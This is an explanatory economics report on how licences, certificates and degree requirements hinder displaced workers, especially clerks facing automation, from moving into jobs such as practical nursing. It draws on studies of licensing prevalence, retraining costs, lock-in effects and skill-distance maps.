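# Formal qualification requirements as barriers to new occupations for workers displaced by automation

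## What formal qualification requirements are and which workers meet them

A formal qualification requirement is a requirement that a worker hold a licence, vocational certificate or university degree before an employer will hire them into an occupation, or before they may lawfully practise it. Such requirements are a serious obstacle for displaced workers, meaning people who lost a job because the work disappeared, since the jobs still on offer are often in occupations for which these workers lack the qualifications.

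Suppose an American office clerk's employer has handed the filing, scheduling and routine letters to software. Nursing homes in her town need licensed practical nurses, who give basic nursing care under the direction of registered nurses and doctors. She keeps accurate records, is used to dealing with anxious people, and can wash, feed and lift a frail adult after years of looking after a parent. She can't yet dress a surgical wound, but even if she could, no nursing home could lawfully employ her as a practical nurse without a licence. Every state requires one, and the usual way to get it starts with an accredited course of 12 to 14 months, according to Joslin and McKenna's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways*, a June 2026 paper from the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of much licensing.

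### The documents and who asks for them

A licence is permission from a public authority to work in an occupation for pay, and doing so without one is illegal. In the United States the authority is usually a state, but cities license some trades, such as taxi driving, and the federal government licenses others, such as stockbroking. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, Kleiner and Krueger (2009) surveyed American workers. About 85 percent of licence holders had to pass an exam to get their licence, more than half had to complete an internship or apprenticeship, and almost 43 percent needed at least a college degree.

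Certification attests to a skill or protects a job title, but anyone may do the work without it. For example, an American garage can employ an uncertified car mechanic. Certificates may be issued by a government or a private body. A credential's name doesn't always show whether it is a certificate or a licence. Kleiner and Krueger point out that a Certified Public Accountant holds a licence.

Registration is the least demanding requirement. The worker files a name, address and qualifications with a government agency before starting, and sometimes pays a fee or posts a bond, but does not have to meet any particular standard. Registration alone would hardly stop the clerk, but licensing can later replace it. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, traced state and federal rules for more than 250 occupations from 1870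 to 2020 and found that licensing requirements eventually replaced more than half of the certification and registration policies. States seldom repealed a licensing requirement once they had adopted it.

A standardised certificate is a vocational credential with the same content and examination everywhere in a country or state. The best-known is the German apprenticeship certificate. Trainees usually split two to three and a half years between a firm and a vocational school, following a national curriculum for one recognised occupation, and then sit a final examination. In most of these occupations, firms can legally hire someone without the certificate, but employers ask for it by custom, partly because they know exactly what it covers. Some occupations also have legal entry requirements, and these are not always for safety. VoxEU's *Rethinking occupational entry regulations* describes how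 Germany brought back a licensing rule for coopers, who make wooden casks, to preserve an old tradition.

When an employer requires a degree that the law does not, it can drop the requirement at any time. Employers treat certifications in much the same way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks workers whether their job requires the credential they hold, and counts requirements set by employers as well as by law. *Professional certifications and occupational licenses* (Cunningham, 2019) reports that in 2018, 87 percent of licence holders said yes, as did 60 percent of people who held only a certification. Because a certification gives no legal authority to work, most of that 60 percent must reflect employers' requirements. Applicants without the credential are excluded either way, but an employer can waive its own requirement but not a legal one.

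### The skill gap and the credential gap

The clerk has a skill gap, because she lacks abilities that the new occupation needs, such as wound care and giving medicines safely. She also has a credential gap, because she lacks the required document. People often call both a lack of "qualifications", which hides that a worker can have either gap without the other.

A lawyer who moves between American states may have almost all the skills she needs but lack the required licence, since a licence from one state does not necessarily allow practice in another. By contrast, only 6.4 percent of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs hold a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, so a displaced clerk's main barrier to becoming a programmer is that she doesn't know how to program, along with any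 degree the employer wants.

Training narrows a skill gap, but it closes a credential gap only if it leads to the required qualification. A worker who already has the skill may still have to complete the whole course to qualify. Joslin and McKenna report that the average American licence requires 362 days of education, one examination and almost $300 in fees. Course length only loosely reflects how difficult or risky the work is. In their example, Texas requires 70 days of education or experience to shampoo hair, twice the educational requirement for an emergency medical technician.

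A missing credential can reflect a real lack of skill. Patients can't easily judge a nurse's competence in advance, and an employer can't judge it very well from a half-hour interview, so both rely on the credential. Carollo and colleagues found that states were more likely to license occupations in which errors have serious consequences for consumers, tasks are complex and contact with people is frequent, and tended to license them earlier. They also found that licensing later spread to work where the case for protecting consumers is weaker. How much skill workers without the credential lack therefore varies by occupation, and for practical nursing the gap is surely considerable.

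### How many workers need a licence

Kleiner and Krueger report that fewer than 5 percent of American workers in the early 1950s were in occupations that their state licensed. The share reached almost 18 percent in the 1980s and at least 20 percent by 2000. Carollo and colleagues worked from the laws themselves and found a similar rise, from about 5 percent in 1950 to over 20 percent today. New laws account for most of the rise, though the growth of service jobs has mattered more in recent decades.

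Recent estimates of the share of workers subject to licensing run from about a fifth to 29 percent, partly because researchers count different things. Carollo and colleagues measure how many people work in occupations that a licensing law covers. They warn that this is not the share who hold a licence, since some workers are in a trial period or ignore the rule. Surveys ask people directly, so their results depend on how the questions are worded. Kleiner and Krueger's telephone survey of 2,513 people in the summer of 2008 asked whether respondents had a licence or certification that a government agency required for their job, and about 35 percent said they did. A follow-up question asked whether someone without the document could legally do the same work, and excluding those who said yes left 29 percent.

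The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a broader question. Its monthly household survey asks whether a person has any active professional certification or licence, and then whether a government issued it. The count therefore includes people who don't use their licence at work and people whose government certification is legally optional. The resulting figure, 21.6 percent of workers in 2025, is the lower of the two, although one would expect the broader question to produce the higher one.

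Under-reporting is part of the explanation. *Understanding the Data on Occupational Licensing* (Furth 2016), an analysis for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found that 18 percent of physicians and surgeons in the Bureau's survey appeared to have no licence, which is implausible. One household member often answers for the others, and people who answered for themselves were about 2 percentage points more likely to report a licence.

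The 2008 survey's weaknesses, by contrast, probably inflate its estimate of how many workers hold licences. Its response rate was 17.9 percent. When the survey firm tried to check a sample of reported licence holders against public records, it found information on 71 people and believed that 20 of them had answered wrongly. Kleiner and Krueger reply that the checkers may have searched the records of the wrong level of government, and they see no reason why licence holders would be more likely to take part in the survey.

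Some rough arithmetic brings the estimates closer together. If workers in every licensed occupation under-reported their licences as much as physicians do, the Bureau's 21.6 percent would become about 26 percent. Leaving out the 13 percent of licence holders who say their job doesn't require the licence would bring that down to about 23 percent. So probably a little under a quarter of American workers need a licence for their job.

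Pagliero and Koumenta, in *Occupational Licensing in the European Union*, used an EU-wide survey of workers and found that licensing affects about 22 percent of them, with large differences between countries. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, assembled surveys from 44 countries and found a typical share of about 25 percent, ranging from 14 percent in Denmark to 42.5 percent in India, with the United States at 28 percent and Germany at almost 33. All these figures are self-reported by workers. They also leave out qualifications that employers customarily demand but the law does not require, so they understate the formal barriers to changing occupation in countries like Germany, where firms expect a certificate for many jobs that need no licence.

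Licensing rates differ widely between occupations, and for the clerk these differences matter more than the averages. In 2025, only 8.9 percent of Americans in office and administrative support and 8.6 percent in factory production held a licence, compared with 33.4 percent in healthcare support, 48.3 percent in education and library work, and 71.3 percent among healthcare practitioners and technicians. Someone who leaves an office or a factory for a hospital or a school thus moves from work that rarely needs a licence to work that often does. Joslin and McKenna cite estimates that more than half of "middle-skills" jobs, which need more than a high school diploma but less than a four-year degree, require a government licence. That looks too high, because they also say that such jobs make up more than half of the labour market and that 20 to 30 percent of other jobs need a licence. Together,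 these figures would mean that well over a third of all workers need a licence, more than any of the national surveys found.

### Requirement levels and exposure to automation

The German classification of occupations assigns every job one of four requirement levels according to its complexity. The level depends on the job, not the worker's qualifications, so a trained baker who cleans offices is working at helper level. IAB (2024), the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, describes each level by the education it typically assumes. A hospital employs people at all four levels. BIBB, the federal institute for vocational training, explains that supervisors such as ward managers belong at the specialist level because their work is more complex than a skilled worker's and less complex than a senior manager's.

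IAB also estimated the automation exposure of each level, that is, the share of an occupation's tasks that existing technology could do.

| Requirement level | Usual qualification | Hospital example | Automatable tasks, 2022 | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | None, or brief training | Nursing assistant | 57% | Roughly none |
| Skilled worker | Vocational training of at least two years | Nurse | 62% | +3.5 points |
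| Specialist | Master craftsman, technician or bachelor's degree | Ward manager | 50% | +5.1 points |
| Expert | University course of at least four years | Doctor | 36% | +9.7 points |

The percentages are employment-weighted averages over all occupations at a level, so they are a poor guide to the hospital jobs in particular. To obtain them, three coders separately researched whether an existing machine or program could do each of more than 9,000 work tasks entirely without a person. An occupation's exposure is the number of its tasks that could be automated in this way divided by the number of its core tasks. IAB has no data on how long each task takes, so long and short tasks count the same.

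Helper and skilled jobs were still the most exposed in 2022, but exposure rose fastest among experts, mainly because of generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Exposure rose by about 30 percentage points for software developers and from 20 to 40 percent for journalists, while about half of all occupations saw no change. It stayed low in teaching and social work. About 38 percent of German employees in jobs covered by social insurance worked in an occupation where at least 70 percent of tasks could be automated, up from 34 percent in 2019. Language models have become far more capable since 2022, so exposure among specialists and experts is probably higher now.

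Exposure to automation is not the same as job loss. IAB stresses that its ratings measure only technical feasibility, that firms keep workers who are cheaper, more flexible or better than machines, and that employers have often left automatable work to people in the past. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* forecasts uneven labour-market effects from AI and argues for targeted policy over sweeping intervention, but this forecast does not measure how many workers have been displaced.

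The qualification a displaced worker lacks also depends on the level of the old job. Helpers usually have no vocational certificate, so almost any higher-level job requires a credential they don't have. Skilled workers, the group with the most automatable tasks, have a certificate, but for the occupation they are leaving. For example, a German industrial clerk has typically passed a national examination after three years of training, but to work as a nurse in Germany she would need another three-year course and a state licence.

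## How a requirement changes a worker's decision to switch occupation

A formal qualification requirement raises the cost of switching occupation, for example when a displaced clerk considers becoming a nurse. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* (Jackson, 2023), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, sets out a simple model of this choice. A worker either stays and earns the current wage, or moves to a new occupation in the same local labour market and earns the new wage minus the cost of the move. Each option also has a personal value separate from the wage, which for nursing would be lower if the clerk dislikes hospitals. The worker chooses the option with the higher total.

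### The choice model

Write V for the wage gain from moving, c for the cost, and ν (the Greek letter nu) for how widely personal preferences differ between workers. Jackson assumes that preferences follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that keeps the mathematics simple. The odds that a worker moves are then e^((V − c)/ν). When few workers move, the odds are almost the same as the mobility rate, which is the share who move, so

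log(mobility rate) ≈ (1/ν)(V − c)

The approximation is close at realistic rates. If 5 percent of workers move, the log of the rate is −3.00 and the log of the odds is −2.94.

A low mobility rate implies that V − c is negative. Leaving preferences aside, most workers would lose by moving, and the few who do move like the new work unusually well or are unusually tired of the old. A higher cost shrinks this group. If ν is $10,000, another $5,000 of cost multiplies the odds of moving by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, so about four in ten moves no longer happen. If ν is $20,000, only about two in ten are lost, because more workers have preferences strong enough to outweigh the cost.

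In Jackson's model, anyone who moves into a licensed occupation pays a regulatory cost, R, which covers monetary costs such as fees. Every move also has a non-monetary cost, such as the strain of starting again, which may differ between licensed occupations (N_L) and unlicensed ones (N_U). The gap in log entry rates between licensed and unlicensed occupations is

−(1/ν)(R + N_L − N_U)

Everyone who enters a licensed occupation faces R, whatever their previous occupation, so a higher R always means fewer entrants. But if cautious people, who dislike changing jobs anyway, tend to choose licensed occupations, then N_L is larger than N_U, and a simple comparison of entry rates overstates the effect of the licence.

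Licensing has an ambiguous effect on exit, because whether leavers need a new licence depends on the occupation they enter. A nurse needs one to become a schoolteacher but not to become an office manager. Jackson's formula for exit simplifies to the entry gap multiplied by (s_L + s_U − 1), where s_L is the share of licensed workers who are still in licensed work at the end of the period and s_U is the share of unlicensed workers who are still in unlicensed work. If nobody crosses between the two, the multiplier is 1, and licensing reduces exit as much as entry. If half of each group crosses, the multiplier is 0, and licensing has no effect on exit. If everyone crosses, it is −1, and licensed workers leave their occupations more often than unlicensed ones.

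Jackson puts both shares at 0.96, which gives a multiplier of 0.92. But the large majority of the workers counted never switched occupation. Crossing must be more common among those who did, so the relevant multiplier is probably well below 0.92. This fits Jackson's estimates, which show a clear reduction in entry and a smaller reduction in exit that could be due to chance.

The model also assumes that the wage gain from moving is the same whether or not either job needs a licence. But a licence may raise pay, which would give licensed workers a reason to stay and make licensed jobs more attractive to outsiders. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that only some states license. They estimate that licensing raises wages by about 15 percent, but that the extra pay covers only about 60 percent of what the compulsory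 training costs workers. On these figures, higher pay reduces the deterrent effect of a licence without removing it.

### A worked example

Jackson's model covers a single period, but a worker pays for training once and then earns the higher wage for years. In an illustrative case, a worker earns $32,000 a year in an unlicensed job and could earn $42,000 in a licensed one. The licence requires a year of unpaid training and $5,000 in fees. Including lost wages, the move costs her $37,000, which she recovers in 3.7 years of work at the extra $10,000 a year. If she has only a 60 percent chance of finishing the course and being hired, and would otherwise return to her old wage, her expected gain is $6,000 a year and she needs about 6.2 years to recover the cost.

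Age matters a great deal to the decision. For a worker who retires at 65, a year of training started at 30 leaves 34 years in the new job, while the same training started at 60 leaves four.

Money earned later is also worth less than money in hand. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, allow for this with a standard investment formula. Retraining pays if

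δ × (1 − (1/(1 + r))^N)/r − C > 0

where δ is the yearly gain in earnings, N the number of working years left, r the real interest rate and C the cost. In their own example, training costs $10,000 and raises earnings by $2,000 a year, and the interest rate is 2 percent. A 30-year-old who expects to work another 35 years gains $40,000 after costs, and a 50-year-old with 15 years left gains $15,700. The 50-year-old would need a raise of $3,900 a year, nearly twice as much, to have the same incentive.

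The table applies the formula to the illustrative worker, with a 4 percent interest rate from the third row on. The fourth row adds a $15,000 allowance during the training year. In the last row, she gets no allowance, has already lost her job and would need six months to find another, which would pay $26,000.

| Case | Cost | Expected yearly gain | Working years to recover cost | Net gain if she starts at 30 | Net gain if she starts at 60 |
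|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success | $37,000 | $10,000 | 3.7 | $303,000 | $3,000 |
| 60% chance of success | $37,000 | $6,000 | 6.2 | $167,000 | −$13,000 |
| 60% chance, discounted | $37,000 | $6,000 | 7.2 | $73,500 | −$15,200 |
| 60% chance, discounted, with allowance | $22,000 | $6,000 | 4.0 | $88,500 | −$200 |
| 60% chance, discounted, already displaced | $18,000 | $9,600 | 2.0 | $158,700 | $16,800 |

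For a worker aged 30, the training pays off in every row. For a 60-year-old, it gains only $3,000 even when success is certain, and discounting turns that gain into a loss of about $700. An allowance of $15,000 almost closes the gap for the older worker, but it doesn't reduce the cost to society because it shifts part of that cost to taxpayers.

As the formula predicts, Jacobson and colleagues found that the older displaced workers in Washington State were in the early 1990s, the less likely they were to enrol in community college courses. Older men who did enrol completed nearly as many credits as younger men. One explanation is that older workers had fewer working years left. The researchers add that older workers may also have gained less from a given course.

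The example is conservative for some occupations. Joslin and McKenna give the median pay of licensed practical nurses as $62,340. A clerk on $32,000 who reached that wage would recover $37,000 in about 15 months of work, although a new nurse would probably start below the median. If switching pays off that quickly, clerks who don't switch must have other reasons, such as a low chance of finishing, a strong dislike of the work, or no way to live for a year without pay.

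### Lock-in as part of the cost

Most of the cost in the example is lost pay. A displaced worker has no wage to give up, but she gives up the job she might have found if she had spent the year searching. Economists call this the lock-in effect, the fall in employment and earnings while a trainee is on a course instead of working or searching. In the last row of the table it comes to $13,000, half a year's pay at $26,000 a year.

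IZA World of Labor's *How to minimize lock-in effects of programs for unemployed workers* describes lock-in as an indirect cost that often matters more than the direct cost of the programme. Lock-in arises partly because trainees have less time to look for work. Caseworkers also often stop placing trainees and relax the rules on job search for them, because in most countries trainees don't count as unemployed in measures of caseworkers' performance. Income support usually continues during the course, which makes finding a job less urgent. When the course ends in a certificate, both trainees and employers have good reason to wait until the trainee has it.

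For this last reason, lock-in is usually largest in long courses that lead to a formal vocational qualification, as evaluations of German retraining have found. Workers who lack a required credential have to take these courses. IZA World of Labor suggests replacing one long programme with a series of short ones, each followed by a period of job search. This works badly where only the complete qualification allows someone to practise. Trainees who have finished a third of a nursing course can't work as nurses, so they have little reason to take other work between units, and the breaks may only lengthen the training.

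Lock-in also does the most harm to people who would have found work quickly. It is larger early in a spell of unemployment and when jobs are plentiful. IZA World of Labor therefore recommends holding long courses back until someone has been unemployed for perhaps nine to twelve months, unless their prospects are particularly bad from the start. But waiting leaves displaced workers less time to recover the cost of a course. If the 60-year-old in the example waits a year, she has three years left instead of four. If automation has removed most openings in her old occupation, searching for a similar job may also be a poor use of that year. In that case the exception for people with bad prospects applies to her, and she would miss few job offers by starting early.

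### When the worker has already lost the job

Jackson's model assumes that every worker has a job, knows both wages for certain, and can pay the cost of moving. Displacement undermines all three assumptions, and the effects don't all go in the same direction.

Once a worker has lost her job, the pay from a new occupation should be compared with the pay from the best job she could get without retraining, which is often less than she earned before. Jacobson and colleagues say that long-serving workers who lose their jobs could easily lose around 20 percent of their previous earnings, so the drop from $32,000 to $26,000 in the example is realistic. The wage gain from moving rises to $16,000, and the cost falls because she gives up less pay while she trains. In this example, displacement therefore makes retraining more attractive. Kleiner and Xu (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market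 Fluidity*, found that licensing is a weaker barrier for people entering from outside employment than for people who already have jobs. They attribute this to the lower opportunity cost of the time needed to get a licence. Jackson's estimates can't be used to test this because the sample excludes unemployed people.

Some workers can't pay for training even when it would be worthwhile. In Jackson's formula, a dollar of cost cancels a dollar of wage gain, as if the worker could always borrow against her future pay. But a worker with $3,000 in savings can't go a year without pay, however much the training would raise her wages. The Hamilton Project's *Labor Force to Lecture Hall* (2023) points out that when jobs are scarce, workers give up less in earnings by studying but find it harder to get credit. Brookings (2016) gives the lack of money for upfront costs as one reason why unemployed workers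 train less than would be worthwhile. Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* models an economy in which displaced workers change jobs slowly and can borrow only a little. Firms in the model ignore the fact that automating lowers displaced workers' incomes just when they can least borrow. The paper concludes that firms automate too quickly, and that a government would want to slow them down on efficiency grounds even if it cared nothing about equality.

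Clerical workers are particularly likely to be short of savings. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. The rating gives equal weight to liquid savings, the similarity of the workers' skills to those used in other jobs, the density of the local labour market, and the share of workers aged 55 or over. About 6.1 million Americans work in occupations that combine high exposure to AI with a low rating, and most of these are clerical and administrative. General office clerks are at the 22nd percentile. The ratings are averages for whole occupations, so many clerks will be better or worse placed. Because the ratings compare jobs by skills and work activities, a similar job that requires a licence counts the same as one open to anybody, which probably makes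 some workers look more mobile than they are.

Displaced workers also know less about the wages on offer. Brookings notes that unemployed people may lack good information about what training is worth. Even an accurate figure for today's wage can mislead when many people lose similar jobs at once, because they may all retrain for the same occupation and push its pay down. A small fall in pay can greatly reduce the gain from switching, because the gain is the difference between two wages. If the licensed wage in the example falls by 5 percent, from $42,000 to $39,900, the yearly gain falls by 21 percent.

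Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this crowding. Limited instructors, course places and counsellors cap the number of people who can complete retraining each year. When the queue is short, each worker's chance of finishing in a given year depends only on the normal length of retraining. As the queue grows, the number finishing approaches the cap and each worker's chance falls. Those who finish enter the occupations that are hiring together, which lowers wages there. So c rises and V falls at the same time. Unlike in Jackson's model, workers can also leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring, and they do so when that is worth more to them than continuing to wait.

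Levy Yeyati compares a slow and a fast spread of the same technology, with the same total number of jobs lost. When the main phase of adoption takes 14.6 years, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. When it takes 4.4 years, 26 percent do. The 8 percent is a benchmark drawn from data on displaced workers, and the 26 percent comes from a simulation in which at most about 2.6 percent of the workforce can retrain each year. Each worker waiting to retrain also slows down the others, and none of them has a reason to take that into account.

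### What the credential is for

How much of the cost to workers is justified depends on what the credential does, and there are three main accounts of this. In human capital theory, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, training makes people more productive and the document certifies their skill. In Lester Thurow's queueing theory, employers treat the document as a signal that its holder is easy to train, whatever the course taught. Sociologists who write about closure argue that a requirement shuts out competitors and so protects the pay of people already in the occupation. More than one account may be true of the same occupation, but they lead to different predictions about workers who have the training without the document, or the reverse.

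Suppose a state gave practical nursing licences to a thousand clerks without training them. If the licence certifies skill, nursing homes would soon find that the clerks couldn't do the work. If employers couldn't tell them from trained nurses, patients would be at risk and the licence would lose value for everyone who held it. If the licence signals trainability, the result would depend on how the state picked the clerks. Those who would have passed the course would do well after some instruction on the job, while those picked by lottery would on average fall short of employers' expectations. If the licence mainly restricts entry, as the closure account holds, the clerks would do the job about as well as anyone else, and the main losers would be existing nurses, whose pay would fall.

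Suppose the clerks took the full course and the state refused them the licence. On the closure account, the course would gain them nothing, because only the licence lets them into the occupation. On the signalling account, it would help them little unless employers could see that they had been admitted and had finished, which would itself be the signal. On the skill account, the clerks would be as productive as licensed nurses, and an employer who was free to hire them and could check their skills would pay them the same.

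Kleiner and Soltas assume in their model that customers can't tell which workers have trained. Customers pay according to the average quality of the occupation, so a worker who trains voluntarily gets no reward, and too few people train unless the law requires it. Where customers can't check skills, low pay for uncertified workers is therefore weak evidence for closure, because even real skill earns nothing extra without the document.

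Kleiner and Soltas's estimates suggest that whether licensing is worth the price to customers depends on the occupation. Across the occupations that only some states license, customers' greater willingness to pay offsets about 80 percent of the rise in prices. Customers therefore value licensed workers more, whether for their training or for the kind of person who completes it, but not quite enough to justify the higher price. Extrapolating, they estimate that licensing an occupation that no state now licenses would on average add nothing to what customers would pay, while licensing raises willingness to pay by 50 percent in occupations that every state licenses, such as practical nursing. They also note that existing workers, whom a new law often exempts, tend to support licensing, as the closure account would predict.

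Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced men in Washington State earned more after taking community college courses, but those who completed a degree earned no more than their individual courses would predict. This favours the view that training raises earnings through the skills it teaches rather than the credential. The evidence is limited because very few of the displaced workers took enough courses to earn any credential.

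The three accounts also affect how much of the illustrative worker's $37,000 a reform could save. Suppose an experienced applicant needs only three months of the one-year course to learn the skills she lacks. About $8,000 of her lost pay then goes to closing her skill gap, a cost she would have to bear under any sensible rule. The other $24,000 goes only to closing her credential gap. If she needs nine months instead, the proportions are reversed, and dropping the requirement would save her little unless employers would hire her untrained.

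## Studies that map which job moves are feasible

A new qualification is worth paying for only if it leads to an occupation that uses some of the worker's existing skills, pays tolerably and isn't about to be automated too. To find such occupations, some researchers compare what different occupations involve and treat moves between similar ones as feasible. Others look at past moves between occupations, or at how employment responded to wage changes, and infer how easily workers could move in future.

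### Building a map from skills

The most detailed skill map comes from the British innovation foundation Nesta. *Mapping Career Causeways* (Kanders, Djumalieva and colleagues, 2020) compares 1,627 occupations and uses the hotel concierge as its worked example. Concierges tied for the highest automation score among the occupations the report lists, 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only about a quarter of their tasks looked hard to automate.

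The first step is to profile each occupation using two public databases, the European Commission's ESCO and the US government's O*NET. The concierge's profile includes skills such as greeting guests and handling complaints, features of the work such as time spent on the telephone, the typical level of education and experience, and typical pay of £19,000 a year.

The second step is to compute the skill distance between every pair of occupations. Kanders and colleagues express it as a similarity score, so a high score means a short distance. The score is an equally weighted average of how similar the two occupations are in essential skills, optional skills, types of work activity, and working conditions. Language software matches skills that are described in different words but have similar meanings.

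The third step is to choose how similar two occupations must be for a move to count as feasible. Kanders and colleagues assumed that moves within the same narrow group of the international occupational classification are usually feasible. Average similarity inside these groups ranged from 0.15 for armed forces occupations to 0.97 for driving instructors, with a median around 0.45. They set the cut-off at 0.30, one standard deviation below the mean. A feasible move must also stay within one level of the old job on O*NET's five-level scale of education, experience and training. Concierges are at level 3, which rules out level 1 jobs such as laundry worker and level 5 jobs such as judge.

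The fourth step removes moves to occupations that pay less than 75 percent of the old one, a threshold of £14,250 for a concierge. The fifth removes moves to occupations at high risk of automation. For workers who start in a high-risk occupation, the new one must also have a lower risk score and a larger share of tasks that are hard to automate.

Eighteen occupations remain for the concierge. Kanders and colleagues describe three of them in detail.

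| Destination | Similarity to concierge | Typical pay | Pay relative to concierge | What is new to the concierge | Safe moves onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel porter | 0.60 | £21,000 | 1.11 | More physical work | 2 |
| Customer experience manager | 0.35 | £38,800 | 2.04 | Strategy, managing, analysing feedback | 6 |
| Social security officer | 0.33 | £28,700 | 1.51 | Social security law, investigating claims | 11 |

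The last two rows show how generous the cut-off is. Moving from concierge to social security officer counts as feasible even for someone with no knowledge of benefit regulations, because both jobs consist largely of helping people and giving them information. Kanders and colleagues call a move "highly viable" only if the similarity is above 0.40. Of the three jobs, only porter would meet that standard.

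They also tested what happens when a worker learns one more skill. Adding "manage staff" to the concierge's profile opened 11 new safe occupations, including restaurant manager and court administrator. About a third of the 100 skills they tried opened none. They treated each new skill as already learned and didn't estimate how long it would take to learn or what it would cost.

The concierge's list is also out of date, because its risk scores are based on 2018 ratings of how suitable each task was for machine learning. The supposedly safe destinations include contact centre clerk, customer service representative and help desk agent, but language models can now do a large part of all three jobs.

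### How many options at-risk workers have

Kanders and colleagues put 217 occupations in their high-risk group. About 16 percent of workers in the United Kingdom were in these occupations, 17 percent in France and 23 percent in Italy. In the UK the share was 21 percent among women and 12 percent among men, perhaps because many women work in retail.

The median high-risk occupation had 27 feasible moves with acceptable pay, against 30 for other occupations. Excluding destinations at high risk of automation reduced these numbers to 15 and 26. Jobs that use similar skills tend to face similar risks, so the easiest moves often lead to another threatened job. Cashiers are an extreme case, since 15 of their 16 moves with acceptable pay led to high-risk occupations.

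Only 3 percent of high-risk occupations had no safe option, but this figure understates the problem. It counts occupations rather than workers, so cashiers and bingo callers count equally, and it includes moves that barely pass the cut-off. If only highly viable moves count, a third of high-risk occupations had no way into a lower-risk one, and most of these were clerical and business jobs. High-risk clerical occupations had 8 safe options on average, compared with almost 30 for managers. Typists had one, and payroll clerks and library assistants had none.

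This map accounts for education only by limiting moves to one level, and this rule doesn't test whether the worker holds a particular qualification. Level 4 jobs typically require an undergraduate degree, yet a level 3 worker without one may move into them. Practical nursing, with its year or so of vocational training, would sit at about level 3, so the rule wouldn't stop the office clerk at level 2 from becoming a nurse. In the median high-risk occupation, differences in education and experience ruled out only about 10 percent of otherwise safe moves, about the same as low pay. The automation test ruled out about half.

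High-risk workers in level 4 jobs had four times as many safe options as those in level 2 jobs. Kanders and colleagues take this as a sign that upskilling widens workers' choices. Part of the difference may come from the study's matching rule, which never matches someone at level 2 with a level 4 job, however similar the work.

The map is discouraging for a clerk considering work in a nursing home, even though it doesn't account for licences. About 1 percent of the safe moves out of high-risk business and administration occupations led to healthcare, and 1 percent led to education. Healthcare work was too different from the work people in these occupations already did. On this evidence, a clerk who wants to become a nurse has a large skill gap as well as a credential gap.

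### Measuring the distance in months of training

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried to turn skill distance into training time. Bechichi, Grundke and colleagues (2018), in *Moving Between Jobs*, used the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults in literacy and numeracy and asks what tasks they do at work. They compared 127 groups of occupations across 31 countries. The shortage that a worker faces in moving from occupation A to occupation B is

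shortage = Σ w × (skill level in B − skill level in A), summed over the skills in which B is higher

where w is the importance of each skill in B. A second sum covers the skills in which A is higher. This is the excess, the ability that the worker would no longer use. The distance therefore depends on the direction of the move: a manager who becomes a clerk has a small shortage and a large excess, and a clerk who becomes a manager has the reverse.

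The economists converted the shortage into training time by estimating how much higher people with an extra year of education score, which was about 7 points in literacy and 7 in numeracy. If workers in the new occupation score 7 points higher on both than the displaced worker, that worker needs about a year of training.

*A digital world of work*, a chapter of the OECD's 2019 *Skills Outlook*, uses these distances to define feasible moves for three amounts of training. Its pay conditions are stricter than Nesta's, and it treats education differently.

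| Condition | Kanders and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Score of at least 0.30 | Literacy and numeracy gap of at most 3.5 points (six months), 7 (one year) or 21 (three years), plus a limit on the gap in work tasks |
| Education | Within one of five levels | For specialised occupations, a common field of study, except with three years of training |
| Pay | At least 75% of the old occupation | At least 90% of the old occupation |
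| Unused skills | No limit | Literacy and numeracy excess of at most 3.5 or 7 points |
| Automation | Destination not at high risk, by 2018 ratings | Probability of automation of 70% or less, by Frey and Osborne's estimates |

With six months of training, about 45 percent of high-risk occupations had at least one acceptable move to a safer occupation. Another 30 percent needed up to a year, and the remaining 25 percent needed longer. This last group includes keyboard operators, metal processing workers and mining and construction labourers. Depending on the country, it accounts for 2 to 6 percent of employment if all workers in these occupations are counted as at risk, and at most 1.5 percent if only those with highly automatable tasks are.

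These results look much bleaker than Nesta's 3 percent, but the two studies disagree less than they appear to. The OECD allows a pay cut of 10 percent, compared with Nesta's 25. It also works with 127 broad occupations, so each has fewer neighbours than in Nesta's list of 1,627. The OECD uses estimates by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, which put many production jobs at high risk, whereas the ratings Nesta used leave out robotics and make factory work look fairly safe.

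The OECD's estimates of training time are probably too low. The OECD says that they cover the gap in literacy and numeracy but only part of the gap in work tasks, because nobody has measured how much an hour of vocational training teaches. If clerks and practical nurses scored the same in literacy and numeracy, a clerk who wanted to become a practical nurse would have no measured gap in those skills. She would still need much of what the licensing course teaches, and that course takes at least a year. The OECD also assumes that every trainee finishes, although it notes that among young people 75 percent complete upper secondary education and 72 percent complete a tertiary course.

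Even so, training a worker from a high-risk occupation for the closest safer ones costs an estimated $28,600 on average in English-speaking countries, of which $21,100 is lost wages.

The OECD's conditions for a feasible job move don't include a licence, and the closest they come to a test for credentials is the field-of-study rule. When workers in the new occupation are concentrated in a few fields of study, at least one of those fields must also be common in the old occupation. Most nurses have presumably studied health and few clerks have, so a clerk could become a nurse only in the three-year scenario, where the rule no longer applies. Nurses have studied health partly because the law requires it, so a formal requirement affects the results indirectly. The OECD does discuss licensing as a barrier in its policy advice, and suggests that regulators consider which occupations could use a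 voluntary certificate instead.

### Models based on how workers have moved

A skill map does not show how many people would make a move. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) was an early attempt to add this. It uses a network in which each point is an occupation and each link is a possible move. The model cuts demand for some occupations and raises it for others, following Frey and Osborne's estimates, and tracks unemployment and long-term unemployment as workers try to move along the links. In the main version, total demand for labour stays the same. When total demand also changes, unemployment shifts considerably in occupations with a low risk of automation as well.

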